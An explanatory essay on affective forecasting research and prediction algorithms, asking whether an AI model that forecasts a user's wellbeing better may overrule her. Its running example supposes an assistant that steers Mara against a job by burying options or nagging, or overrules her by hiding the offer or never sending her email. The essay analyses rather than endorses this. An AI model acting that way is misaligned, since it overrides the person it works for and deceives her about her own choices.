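# How well people and algorithms predict an individual's future wellbeing

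## The argument from better prediction and the terms it uses

An affective forecast is a person's prediction of how they will feel after some event or choice. Psychologists have compared such forecasts with people's later feelings since the 1990s. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), an overview for the Happier Lives Institute, reports that people are consistently good at predicting whether an event will feel pleasant or unpleasant, but much worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Sociologists and computer scientists have also trained algorithms on surveys and official records to predict how individual lives turn out. Both lines of research bear on an old question in moral philosophy, which is whether someone who can tell better than a person what will be good for them may take the decision away from them. The question is now practical because AI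 systems advise people and act for them.

Suppose Mara has been offered a two-year post in Singapore. She rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and expects the move to raise it to 8. Her AI assistant, which handles her correspondence and has access to years of her messages, forecasts a 6 if she goes and a 7 if she stays. She tells it to accept the offer. The assistant could send the acceptance, show her the forecast first, argue against the move until she gives up the idea, or leave the email unsent.

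Parts of this story are already common. In a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve...* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked for twenty minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those in the advice groups reported having followed the model's advice, and the rate stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. The advice produced no lasting gain in wellbeing compared with chatting about hobbies. The 75.6% figure should be discounted somewhat, because it is self-reported and 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice. Even so, an assistant with anything close to that influence could usually change a person's choice without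 blocking it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes exchanges in which the AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about careers, dating and spending, and the users kept coming back for its permission. *Positive Alignment* (2026), by researchers who want AI to support people's long-term interests, raises but does not answer the question of when an AI system may "constrain, redirect or resist" a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing.

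A case for letting the assistant keep Mara at home would need four premises:

1. People mispredict their own future wellbeing, and choose badly as a result.
2. An algorithm predicts a person's wellbeing more accurately than that person does.
3. The algorithm predicts what the choice would change, and not merely how the person's life will go.
4. A forecaster that is better by a wide enough margin may overrule the person for their own good.

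The argument needs all of them. Mara's forecasts could be wrong without her choice being wrong, because if she overrates Singapore and home by the same two points, she will still pick the better one. Even if she forecasts poorly, the assistant could do worse, so the argument also needs predictive superiority, the claim that the algorithm beats the person at forecasting that person's own wellbeing. And the assistant could be right that she will be at 6 in two years, but for reasons unrelated to Singapore. Perhaps her marriage is ending, and people in that position tend to report lower satisfaction wherever they live. Its advice about the job would then be worthless even though its forecast was excellent. Whether a better forecaster may overrule anyone is a moral question on which philosophers disagree, and data alone can't settle it, but data could defeat the argument by showing that its empirical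 claims are false.

### Mill's opposing claim

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the other side in chapter IV of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that even the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false and, even when true, are as likely as not to be misapplied to the individual case. Others may press advice on a person unasked, but "he himself is the final judge". Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly and "in the wrong place".

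Much of this is a factual claim that researchers can test. It is also narrower than a claim about prediction, because Mill credited people with the *means* of knowing their feelings and circumstances. A person can know better than anyone how she feels today and still guess badly how she will feel in two years. Mill was writing about society and its laws. His description of outsiders still fits a statistical model that relies on general presumptions drawn from other people's lives, but it doesn't fit an assistant that has read someone's messages for years, which is no longer looking "merely from without".

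Even very rich records leave things out. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study. Hundreds of researchers had already tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 pieces of survey data. The best algorithm predicted an average of 3.04 out of 4 for a girl called Lola, who reported 3.75. During a chaotic stretch of her childhood, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents had supplied an address that let her enrol in a better school. The survey data didn't include this help. Lundberg and colleagues sought out children whose grades the algorithm had got badly wrong, so Lola's case can't show how often records fail in this way. It does illustrate private information, meaning what people know about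 their own plans, feelings and circumstances that no record contains.

Another part of Mill's position is a judgement about what matters, so even perfect forecasts would not refute it. He held that the errors a person makes against advice are "far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain him".

### How studies measure wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them, and researchers nearly always measure it by asking the person. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the OECD's guidance for statistics offices, separates three components: a person's considered evaluation of their life, their feelings at a particular time, and their sense that what they do is worthwhile. Life evaluation is the most common measure. By 2023, close to 90% of the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys.

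The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) gives the standard wording for life satisfaction: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers run from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". For feelings, interviewers ask how much of the time yesterday the person felt happy, worried, calm or sad, again from 0 to 10. One measure can rise while the other falls. Mara might spend most days in Singapore tired and worried and still rate her life higher because her career is finally advancing, so a forecast that she will be "less happy" means little unless the forecaster specifies the measure.

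The OECD recommends questions about how people felt yesterday only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, because a single day may not be typical of a person's life and only a large sample evens this out. Mara's mood on one Tuesday would therefore be a poor test of a forecast about her. The OECD also rules out proxy answers, where one member of a household reports another's wellbeing. An algorithm might predict Mara's answer better than she can, but checking the prediction would still require her to answer.

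The OECD treats subjective wellbeing, which includes life satisfaction, as one component of wellbeing alongside income, health, safety and social connections. So a correct forecast of life satisfaction can still omit much of what a person cares about.

### Informing, steering and overruling

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and is done only because the one acting believes it will do them good. Lying and the threat of force are clear cases, but a warning label on a cigarette packet is not, since it leaves the smoker as free as before.

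Assistants will mostly operate between the label and the threat. *Internal and External Paternalism* broadens the first condition to include interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty. This broader version suits software that shapes choices through conversation. It defines paternalism as interfering with or steering a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

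Mara's assistant *informs* her if it shows her the forecast of 6 against 7, the reasons for it and its margin of error, and then does what she asks. It *steers* her if it arranges things so that she is more likely to decline, for example by drafting a refusal but leaving her to write the acceptance herself, putting the employer's worst reviews at the top, or bringing up her last bout of homesickness every evening. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call the gentler forms of steering nudges. Nudges change behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension and lets them opt out. The assistant *overrules* her if it turns the job down in her name or never sends her email. It also overrules her if it hides the offer, because she cannot take an option she does not know she has.

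The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an opt-in mode in which users could ask the assistant to act as a coach and challenge them. The assistant would have to give reasons for its pushback, and the user could always override it. A person who chose such a coach would have agreed to the pressure, so the coaching would not be paternalistic by Dworkin's conditions. It is less clear whether the users in *Who's in Charge?* consented. They repeatedly asked for verdicts, but asking whether one is doing the right thing does not amount to agreeing to take orders.

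Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends themselves. A wellbeing forecast can reveal only a mistake about means. If Mara is moving because she expects to be happier in Singapore, a forecast of 6 conflicts with her reason for going. But if she is moving to pay for her father's care, the forecast doesn't show that she is mistaken, and an assistant that stopped her would be replacing her aim with its own. Dworkin also points out that whether interference does more good than harm is only partly an empirical question, because being able to decide for oneself may be part of what makes a life go well.

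### Bias, accuracy and R²

"Better" prediction can mean two different things. Bias is how far forecasts are too high or too low on average. Accuracy is how closely they track the differences between cases, so that people with higher forecasts really do end up with higher outcomes. The commonest score in studies of life outcomes, R², is sensitive to both. It compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who knows nothing about the individuals and guesses the average every time:

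R² = 1 − (sum of the forecaster's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. A forecaster who does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. The table applies the formula to five invented people, using an average of 6 from earlier data on other people.

| | Actual life satisfaction | Guessing the average | Algorithm's forecast | Person's own forecast |
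|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Chloe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Ella | 8 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| R² | | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |

The algorithm's errors are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 4, so its R² is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Each person's own forecast is 2 points too high, so the people's squared errors add up to 20 and their R² is 1 − 20/10 = −1. By this score the algorithm is much more accurate than the people, who would have done better to guess the average.

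Yet their forecasts put all five in the right order with exactly the right gaps between them. Their only error is an upward bias of 2 points, so subtracting 2 from every forecast would raise their R² to 1. The algorithm has no bias, but it still does not distinguish between Ben, Chloe and Dev. Real forecasts are never this tidy, but even so, evidence that people overestimate their future feelings on average does not establish that an algorithm would predict those feelings better. An average error can also be remedied simply by informing people of it.

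R² can also make forecasts seem more accurate than they are. It measures the reduction in squared error, and the typical error in points falls by a smaller proportion. With the algorithm's R² of 0.6, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about 1.4 points to 0.9. With an R² of 0.2, it would fall by only about a tenth.

The score means little unless it comes from held-out data, from people who were not in the training set. A model with thousands of variables can fit chance patterns in its training data almost perfectly and then predict badly for someone new. Choosing among many models adds another problem, because some will do well on any given test by luck. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, so they chose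 the best one using one set of families and scored it on another.

Lundberg and colleagues separate two possible causes of a low score on held-out data. Learning error is the gap between a forecast and the true average outcome among people with the same record, and better methods or more cases can reduce it. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among those people. If two of them have identical records and one later reports a 4 and the other an 8, the best possible forecast is 6 for both, and it misses by 2 points each time. No algorithm can improve on that without new information about them. Some of that information may not exist yet, because the events that will separate the two haven't happened, and some is already known to the person but missing from the record. Mara may have been lonely at home for a year and told nobody, and nothing in her assistant's files would distinguish her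 from a woman who is content where she is.

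## Errors in people's forecasts of their own feelings

Most of the evidence that people mispredict their own wellbeing concerns the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Researchers test for it by asking people how they will feel after an event, then comparing the answers with how people feel once it has happened. The gap is often large, but psychologists disagree about how much of it is due to errors in prediction.

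### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, reported six studies on which much of the later research builds. In the first, 532 students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27, and their predictions for two months after one averaged 3.89. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. Predictions about a happy event were much more accurate. Students without a partner predicted an average of 5.79 for six months into a relationship, and students who were in relationships averaged between 5.7 and 5.9.

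The weakness of this design is that the forecasts and the experiences came from different groups. Students who had never had a break-up may have included those who would take one hardest, and some of the newly single had presumably ended the relationship themselves. For their second study, Gilbert and colleagues chose failing to get tenure, an event that almost nobody wants. Tenure is a permanent post for which American universities consider junior professors after some years. The researchers asked 33 assistant professors to forecast how happy they would be if they got tenure and if they didn't, and asked 67 people who had already had their decision how happy they were.

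| | Forecast happiness (1 to 7) | Reported happiness (1 to 7) | Number reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Years 1–5 after missing tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Years 6–10 after getting tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| Years 6–10 after missing tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

Professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points to their happiness over the first five years. Among professors who had already been through it, the difference was about 0.5. This is probably the most famous result in the field, but the study included only seven people who had recently been denied tenure, too few to show that the decision made no difference to them. The forecasts for years six to ten were accurate, so the professors knew they would get over a refusal but overestimated how long it would take.

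The third study followed the same people from forecast to outcome, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups. Researchers surveyed 57 voters outside a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had predicted that their happiness would be 4.07 after a defeat. They reported 5.33, slightly above their rating on election day. Supporters of the winner, George W. Bush, were about as happy as they had expected to be.

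When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies, they found a moderate bias for bad events and almost none for good ones. Mara is forecasting a gain, and these data alone give little reason to think that someone who expects a new job to lift her from 7 to 8 is overestimating its effect. The evidence that people also overrate good events comes mostly from other studies.

### Recovery, attention and present feelings

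Gilbert and colleagues used the term immune neglect to explain why people overestimate how long bad events will hurt. When something hurts, people start finding reasons why it matters less. They may decide that the job was dull, the judges were incompetent, or the relationship had been going wrong for months. This works best when they don't notice themselves doing it. Because they don't notice, they don't account for it when they predict how they will feel.

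To isolate this process, the researchers compared a rejection that was easy to explain away with one that was hard to explain away. They had female students apply for a job that paid $25 for trying out products. Half the applicants believed that a single business student would decide alone, after asking questions that had little to do with the work. The other half believed that three business students would judge them separately on relevant questions and would reject them only if all three agreed. All the applicants then received a rejection letter.

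Of these students, 39 had forecast their feelings beforehand. Whether a panel or a lone judge was to decide, they expected to be about 2 points below their starting happiness, on a 10-point scale, ten minutes after a rejection. Ten minutes after being turned down, the students rejected by the panel were 1.26 points below their starting happiness, and those rejected by the lone judge were back to theirs. The students had not foreseen that it would help them that an unfair judge is easy to dismiss.

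The result supports immune neglect, but less strongly than those figures suggest. The overall test for the pattern was not statistically significant, so the support comes from a narrower comparison that the researchers had planned in advance. The students also expected to be 2.1 points down immediately after reading the letter, but were down by only 0.4 to 0.7. They had hardly had time to rationalise anything by then, so something besides immune neglect must also have inflated their forecasts.

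Some evidence of the same process comes from outside the laboratory. A month after the Texas election, before Bush had taken office, Richards's supporters rated him as a better prospective governor than they had expected to. Coleman describes a study of bowel surgery patients in which those whose operation could be reversed were less satisfied with their lives than those whose operation was permanent. This may be because people adapt faster to what they cannot change, but the patients were not randomly assigned to their operations, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

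Another cause is focalism, the tendency to focus on an event when imagining it and overlook everything else that will occupy one's attention afterward, such as work and meals. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which American college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness in the following days because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When the researchers first had fans write out in detail what else they would be doing that week, the overestimate shrank but did not disappear.

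Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, manipulated attention after the event. They turned students down for a paid study, then randomly assigned them to spend ten minutes writing about their plans for the next day, relaxing, or writing about not being chosen. Students who wrote about their plans felt unhappy about the rejection less often than they had forecast. Students who wrote about the rejection felt unhappy about as often as they had forecast or, if anything, slightly more often. Because the tasks were assigned at random, this difference must come from where the students' attention went.

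People can also focus on one feature of an option and neglect the rest. In a 2003 study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, which Coleman summarises, undergraduates forecast their happiness shortly before their university randomly assigned them to dormitories for three years. Their forecasts depended more on the buildings, which differed a great deal, than on the social life, which differed less. Yet when asked directly, they said that social life was more important. Random assignment makes this a strong design, because cheerful students could not choose the nicer halls. Levine and colleagues later calculated that the students had overestimated by about one standard deviation, which is among the larger effects in the field.

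Schkade and Kahneman's 1998 study of California has the same structure. By Coleman's account, people in California and the Midwest rated their life satisfaction almost identically, at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, but both groups expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians did like their weather better, but participants greatly overestimated how much weather matters to overall life satisfaction. The result does not apply directly to Mara and the Singapore sunshine, because participants were judging how satisfied people in two regions are, and nobody in the study moved. The study shows that people have a wrong theory about climate and happiness, which may well distort a forecast about moving, but it did not measure such forecasts.

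People's current state also influences their forecasts. Coleman defines projection bias as exaggerating how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If Mara answers the job offer at the end of a dreadful week in her current office, she may assume that her wish to get away will last, and choose two years abroad because of a mood that would have passed in a few days. The most direct evidence comes from forecasts made when a bodily sensation is missing. Lench and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how strongly they would react because they didn't account for a cue such as the smell of baking cookies. People also underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger, partly because they don't foresee that they will act cheerful.

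These last findings complicate the idea of a general impact bias. Overestimates are more common in the published studies, but a person who overlooks something when forecasting can err in either direction. An adviser who lowered every forecast of strong feelings would make some forecasts less accurate.

### The dispute over what the questions measure

In the standard procedure, researchers ask people to imagine, for example, that their candidate has lost an election, and to predict how happy they will be "in general" a few days later. After the election, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the candidate. Levine and colleagues suspected that people interpreted the two questions differently despite their similar wording. Someone who has just imagined a defeat may take the first question to mean how she will feel about the defeat. If researchers then compare her answer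 with her overall mood, she will seem to have overestimated how unhappy she would be, even if she correctly predicted how she would feel about the defeat.

In one study, 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain forecast their feelings three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election. Half forecast how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half forecast how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to the average forecasts, which were 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9 among Obama's supporters and 3.01 and 3.06 among McCain's.

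The accuracy of the forecasts depended on which question the researchers asked after the election. When asked about their feelings in general, McCain's supporters were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had forecast, but they were as unhappy about Obama's victory as they had said they would be. Obama's supporters overestimated their general happiness by about half a standard deviation and slightly underestimated how happy they would be about the result.

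In a second experiment, 200 students reported how they had understood such a question. Of those given the "in general" version, 75% to 81% said they had taken it to be about their feelings when thinking of the election. Students who interpreted it that way also forecast stronger feelings.

The most useful of these experiments tested a way to reduce the bias. Students forecast how they would feel in the week after getting an exam grade. Some first answered two extra questions, about how happy they would be with the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. These were meant to keep them from reading the usual question, about how happy they would be "in general", as another question about the grade. Most students then got a lower grade than they had expected. Those who had answered only the usual question underestimated their happiness by 1.94 points on a 9-point scale. Those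 who had also answered the extra questions underestimated it by 0.63 points, so the extra questions removed about two-thirds of the bias.

Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 earlier studies, with 9,870 participants, to see whether the pattern held more widely. When researchers had asked after a delay, people had overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations if the question was about feelings in general, and by 0.37 if it was about feelings towards the event. When researchers had asked straight after the event, the overestimate was 0.16 for general questions and almost exactly zero for questions about the event.

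Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, rejected this analysis. They argued that it omitted many studies that contradicted its claim, classified the rest badly, combined experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, showed how the estimates change if the criticisms are accepted. For questions about the event, the bias rises from 0.37 to 0.53 when they are asked after a delay, and from zero to 0.50 when they are asked immediately, or to 0.35 without the disputed studies. These biases are substantial, but the bias remains larger for general questions asked after a delay.

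Much of the dispute is about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues counted even a two-minute pause or a couple of unrelated questions as one. Wilson and Gilbert thought this absurd, since people are obviously still thinking about something that happened two minutes ago. In response, Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment in which people read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and forecast how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. The forecasts averaged 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately after the story averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered two questions about the quality of the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

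A short pause does change the answer people give, so Levine and colleagues had some reason for their rule, but the rule also produced some strange classifications. They listed the job-rejection experiment under delayed questions, presumably because the students' questionnaire contained other items, although the students filled it in straight after reading the letter. Those students had overestimated their immediate unhappiness by about a point and a half, so their forecasts of the first reaction were hardly accurate. Because the smallest category contains only seven studies, moving a few such results from one category to another makes a difference.

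Wilson and Gilbert also argued that misreading the question may itself be a form of focalism, because people who expect an event to dominate their lives take a question about life to be about the event. Levine and colleagues found that students who thought the election more important were no more likely to misread the question. In the exam study, the two clarifying questions also did not lead students to expect to think less about their grade. These results are good evidence that misreading is a separate problem, though importance is only a rough measure of how much someone expects to think about an event.

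On the question that matters for Mara, the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings in general, which are closer to wellbeing than the pang someone feels when a friend brings the event up. The experiments with students are persuasive evidence that the standard method exaggerates this error, and they don't depend on how anyone codes the older studies. They also suggest an easy remedy. An assistant could probably get a better forecast from Mara by asking what most of her days in Singapore would be like than by asking how she would feel about having gone.

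### Which features of feeling people forecast well

Six years later Lench and colleagues, including Levine, divided the impact bias into errors about how strongly people would feel about an event, how often they would feel that way, and how much the event would affect their overall mood. They expected people to predict the strength of their feelings most accurately, because someone asked how she feels about a bad grade is thinking about the grade, just as she was when she made the forecast. But how often she thinks about it depends on what else happens that week, which she can't know in advance.

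The first test followed 643 students in California and Texas, who forecast their feelings two weeks before an exam and reported them two days after learning their grade. On 9-point scales, they overestimated the strength of their feelings by 0.36 points on average, the effect on their mood by 0.55 and the frequency of the feelings by 1.16. The old "in general" question gave a much larger overestimate than these specific questions, at 2.02 points. The difference between the errors for strength and mood was only just statistically significant, so this study alone would be weak evidence that people are especially good at forecasting the strength of their feelings.

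Three weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, 706 people forecast how they would feel a few days and three weeks after the vote if Donald Trump won. The researchers analysed happiness in those who wanted him to win, and anger and fear in the rest. On average, people forecast the strength of their feelings about the result almost perfectly, with an error of 0.04 points on a 9-point scale, but they overestimated the share of the day they would feel that way by about 14 percentage points.

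People's errors in forecasting their mood grew with time. A few days after the election, they had overestimated the share of the day they would spend in a happy, angry or frightened mood by about 8 percentage points. After three weeks the overestimate was about 18 points, and most people had adjusted more than they had expected. Their forecasts of how strongly they would feel when they thought about the result were still fairly accurate. Those who had expected to be furious whenever they thought about it were largely right, but they thought about it less often.

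The sample consisted of undergraduates and paid online volunteers, who were not typical of American voters. The researchers also excluded 313 people who thought that a victory for either candidate would be bad. This made sense for testing the theory, since these people had no outcome to hope for, but it means the study doesn't show how well ambivalent people forecast their feelings. Mara, who likes parts of both her options, may resemble the excluded group more than the committed partisans.

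In a further experiment, Lench and colleagues tested whether the stakes affect this error. They again rejected students for a paid study, and told them it would have paid $5, $40 or $100. Students overestimated how strongly they would feel about the rejection by 1.26 points when the study paid $5, but showed no overestimate when it paid $100. If this pattern extends to large decisions, people may forecast their feelings about them more accurately, but $100 is far less than what is at stake in a decision such as choosing a career.

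### Forecasts of life satisfaction years ahead

Most people soon stop caring about an exam grade or an election. But decisions that someone might want to overrule for a person's own good, such as moving abroad or marrying, affect that person for years, and life satisfaction is the natural measure of those effects. Far fewer studies follow people for that long.

Coleman reports that patients awaiting a kidney transplant predicted that their quality of life would be about 25 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, a year after the operation. It rose by 15. They were right to expect a large improvement, but they overestimated it by two-thirds. Afterwards they remembered their life before the transplant as much worse than they had rated it at the time, which would make the improvement seem closer to what they had predicted. This may partly explain why experience does so little to correct such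 forecasts.

In a study of dialysis, the regular blood-filtering treatment for kidney failure, patients and healthy people reported nearly the same average mood, 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from −2 to +2. Healthy people predicted an average of −0.4 if they were on dialysis. The patients, most of whom must have remembered being healthy, made the opposite mistake and predicted an average of 1.2 if they were well.

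*Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) used a survey that follows the same people over time to compare home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with the ratings they later gave. Buyers were more satisfied after moving into a home of their own, but they had overestimated the long-run gain. Odermatt and Stutzer had earlier found systematic errors in forecasts that people made after marriage, widowhood, unemployment and disability.

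Levine and colleagues' objection to the older experiments applies much less to these studies, because the forecast and the later rating both concern life as a whole and neither question mentions the house. The studies therefore provide some of the best evidence that people mispredict wellbeing itself. They show less easily which belief was wrong. A buyer who forecasts an 8 and reports a 7 five years later may have expected too much of the house, or may have lost a job or fallen ill. Researchers cannot separate these explanations from a single case, so they have to rely on averages over many buyers.

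Forecast errors also vary with age. The economist Hannes Schwandt found that young adults tend to overestimate how satisfied they will be with their lives in five years' time, while older people tend to underestimate it. Newlyweds and first-time home buyers are mostly fairly young, so researchers who don't allow for age may attribute some of their excess optimism to the wedding or the house when people of that age tend to be too optimistic about the future in general.

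If Mara is 28, this pattern would be a reason to trim her forecasts for Singapore and for home alike.

### How much of this is bias and how much is inaccuracy

Nearly all of these results concern bias. Lench and colleagues state that they tested the size of the gap between forecast and experience, not whether people could predict their reactions relative to other people's. A group can have almost no bias even when its members' forecasts are far off, because forecasts that are too high can offset those that are too low.

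Their exam study shows how different the two can be. The researchers reported each average error and how widely individual errors were spread around it. Those two numbers are enough to calculate the typical error, both as it was and as it would have been with the average bias subtracted from every forecast.

| What students forecast | Typical error, in points on a 9-point scale | Typical error after removing the average bias |
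|---|---|---|
| Feelings "in general" | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| How often they would feel that way about the grade | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Effect of the grade on mood | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Strength of feelings about the grade | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Students had the least bias about the strength of their feelings, but their individual forecasts of strength were as far off as their forecasts of mood. Except on the "in general" question, removing the bias would barely have made their forecasts more accurate, so it would have been little use to tell each student, correctly, that people like them usually overestimate. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice in a day.

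Correlations measure whether people who forecast more happiness end up happier than those who forecast less. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which the average correlation between forecast and experienced feelings was 0.28. The square of that correlation, about 0.08, is the highest R² the forecasts could reach with the best possible correction for bias and scale. Uncorrected forecasts would do worse.

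The correlation between predicted and actual feelings depends heavily on the question. In the exam study by Levine and colleagues, it was 0.23 when students answered the usual "in general" question and 0.48 when the extra questions had clarified its meaning, which would raise the best possible R² from about 0.05 to 0.23. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with fewer than a hundred students in each group. When students were asked only how they felt about their grade, their forecasts showed no detectable bias, but the correlation was still only 0.31.

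In the same researchers' election study, students' predicted and actual feelings about the result correlated at 0.89. Much of that correlation probably reflects political allegiance rather than finer insight into their own emotions, because the figure pools Obama's supporters with McCain's. Anyone who knew which candidate a student preferred could have guessed whether the student would be pleased.

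The evidence that people's forecasts are biased is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how accurate they are. The few correlations available suggest that people are mediocre at forecasting their general mood in the days after an event. An algorithm could do better, although none of these studies tested one. The studies also compare people with one another, while Mara has to compare two futures of her own. She might be quite good at telling which of two jobs would suit her, even if she can't tell whether she will end up happier than a colleague.

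## Whether wrong forecasts lead to wrong choices

A person choosing between two futures only needs to know which one is better. Suppose Omar has job offers from a hospital and a bank. He expects to rate his life at 9 if he joins the hospital and at 4 if he joins the bank. If he could live through both, he would report a 7 at the hospital and a 6 at the bank. Both forecasts are off by 2 points, and the difference he expects between the jobs is five times the actual difference, but he still chooses the better job.

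Now suppose he had forecast a 6 for the hospital and a 7 for the bank. Each forecast is 1 point out, half the earlier error, but he takes the worse job.

### When errors change a ranking

Let A be the life satisfaction Omar would report with the better option and B what he would report with the worse one. The error in each forecast is the forecast minus what he would report. He picks the worse option when:

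error for B − error for A > A − B

To rank the jobs wrongly, he has to overrate the worse job, relative to the better one, by more than the true gap between them, which is 1. With forecasts of 9 for the hospital and 4 for the bank, his errors are +2 and −2. He underrates the bank relative to the hospital by 4, so he still ranks the jobs correctly. With forecasts of 6 and 7, his errors are −1 and +1. He overrates the bank relative to the hospital by 2, which is more than the true gap, so he wrongly ranks the bank first.

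If Omar chooses wrongly, he loses the true gap between the options, which the formula implies is always smaller than the difference between his two errors. People most easily confuse options that are almost equally good for them, so they usually lose little by picking the worse one.

The impact bias often leaves the ranking of options unchanged. The assistant professors who exaggerated how much tenure would matter to their happiness were still right to prefer getting it. But exaggerating the gap between two options can lead to a wrong choice when the better one also has a drawback. Suppose the hospital job would mean living apart from his partner, and Omar correctly expects this to take away 2 points. His original forecasts would still put the hospital ahead, by 7 to 4, but in reality the bank would be better, by 6 to 5.

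Forecasting errors are most likely to lead to a wrong choice when they affect one option more than the other. Immune neglect mainly distorts forecasts of bad events, so it may produce such errors in any choice that begins with a loss. Someone thinking of ending a relationship might forecast life with her partner fairly accurately but life after the break-up much too gloomily. If this is common, people probably tend to stay too long in jobs and relationships that no longer suit them.

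### Letting a coin decide

The economist Steven Levitt, in *Heads or Tails* (2020), tested whether people do stay too long. People who quit differ in other ways from people who stay, so he assigned advice at random. In January 2013 he opened a website where people struggling with a decision could pick a question, such as whether to quit their job, and toss a virtual coin. The toss determined whether the site advised them to make the change or to leave things as they were for at least two months. In about a year the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about a break-up. Levitt surveyed people two and six months after the toss.

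A surprising number obeyed. On the decisions that independent raters had judged important, people whom the coin told to make a change were 11 percentage points more likely to have made it than people whom it told to stay put. After six months they were also about 0.24 points happier, on a 10-point scale. Most people in both groups would have done the same thing whichever way the coin fell, so Levitt attributed the whole difference in happiness to the minority whom it had swayed:

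effect of making the change = difference in happiness ÷ difference in the share who changed ≈ 0.24 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 2.2 points

This is a very large effect, about twice the 1.0-point gap between everyone who made a change and everyone who didn't. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points. At two months the estimate was 0.6 points, not distinguishable from zero. For less important decisions, such as whether to go on a diet or get a tattoo, Levitt found no effect on happiness at six months.

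If people chose well, those torn between quitting and staying should have been about equally happy either way. They were much happier after a change, which suggests they had been too reluctant to make one. An assistant relying only on this result would encourage a wavering Mara to take the job in Singapore.

It would rely on weak evidence, though, because the estimates for single decisions are very imprecise. Quitting a job appeared to add 5.2 points after six months, with a margin of error from less than 1 point to almost 10. For moving home, the question closest to Mara's, the coin had almost no influence on what people did in the first two months. The calculation divides by that influence, so it gave an estimated effect of 56 points on a 10-point scale. The six-month estimate was a more plausible 3.2 points, but its margin of error includes a substantial loss.

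The participants were also unusual. Most had heard of the site through Levitt's *Freakonomics* podcast, blog and social media, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All had volunteered to let a coin influence their lives. The estimate applies only to those the coin swayed, so it is no reason to think that people who are content in their jobs should quit.

Many people never answered the six-month survey, some because the study ended before it was due. This would distort the result if happy people were especially likely to reply when the coin had come up in favor of change. Levitt checked for this bias by asking friends whom the participants had named in advance, and found no sign of it. But the check covered fewer than 500 people, too few to rule out a moderate bias, and the entire effect is a difference of a quarter of a point between two groups.

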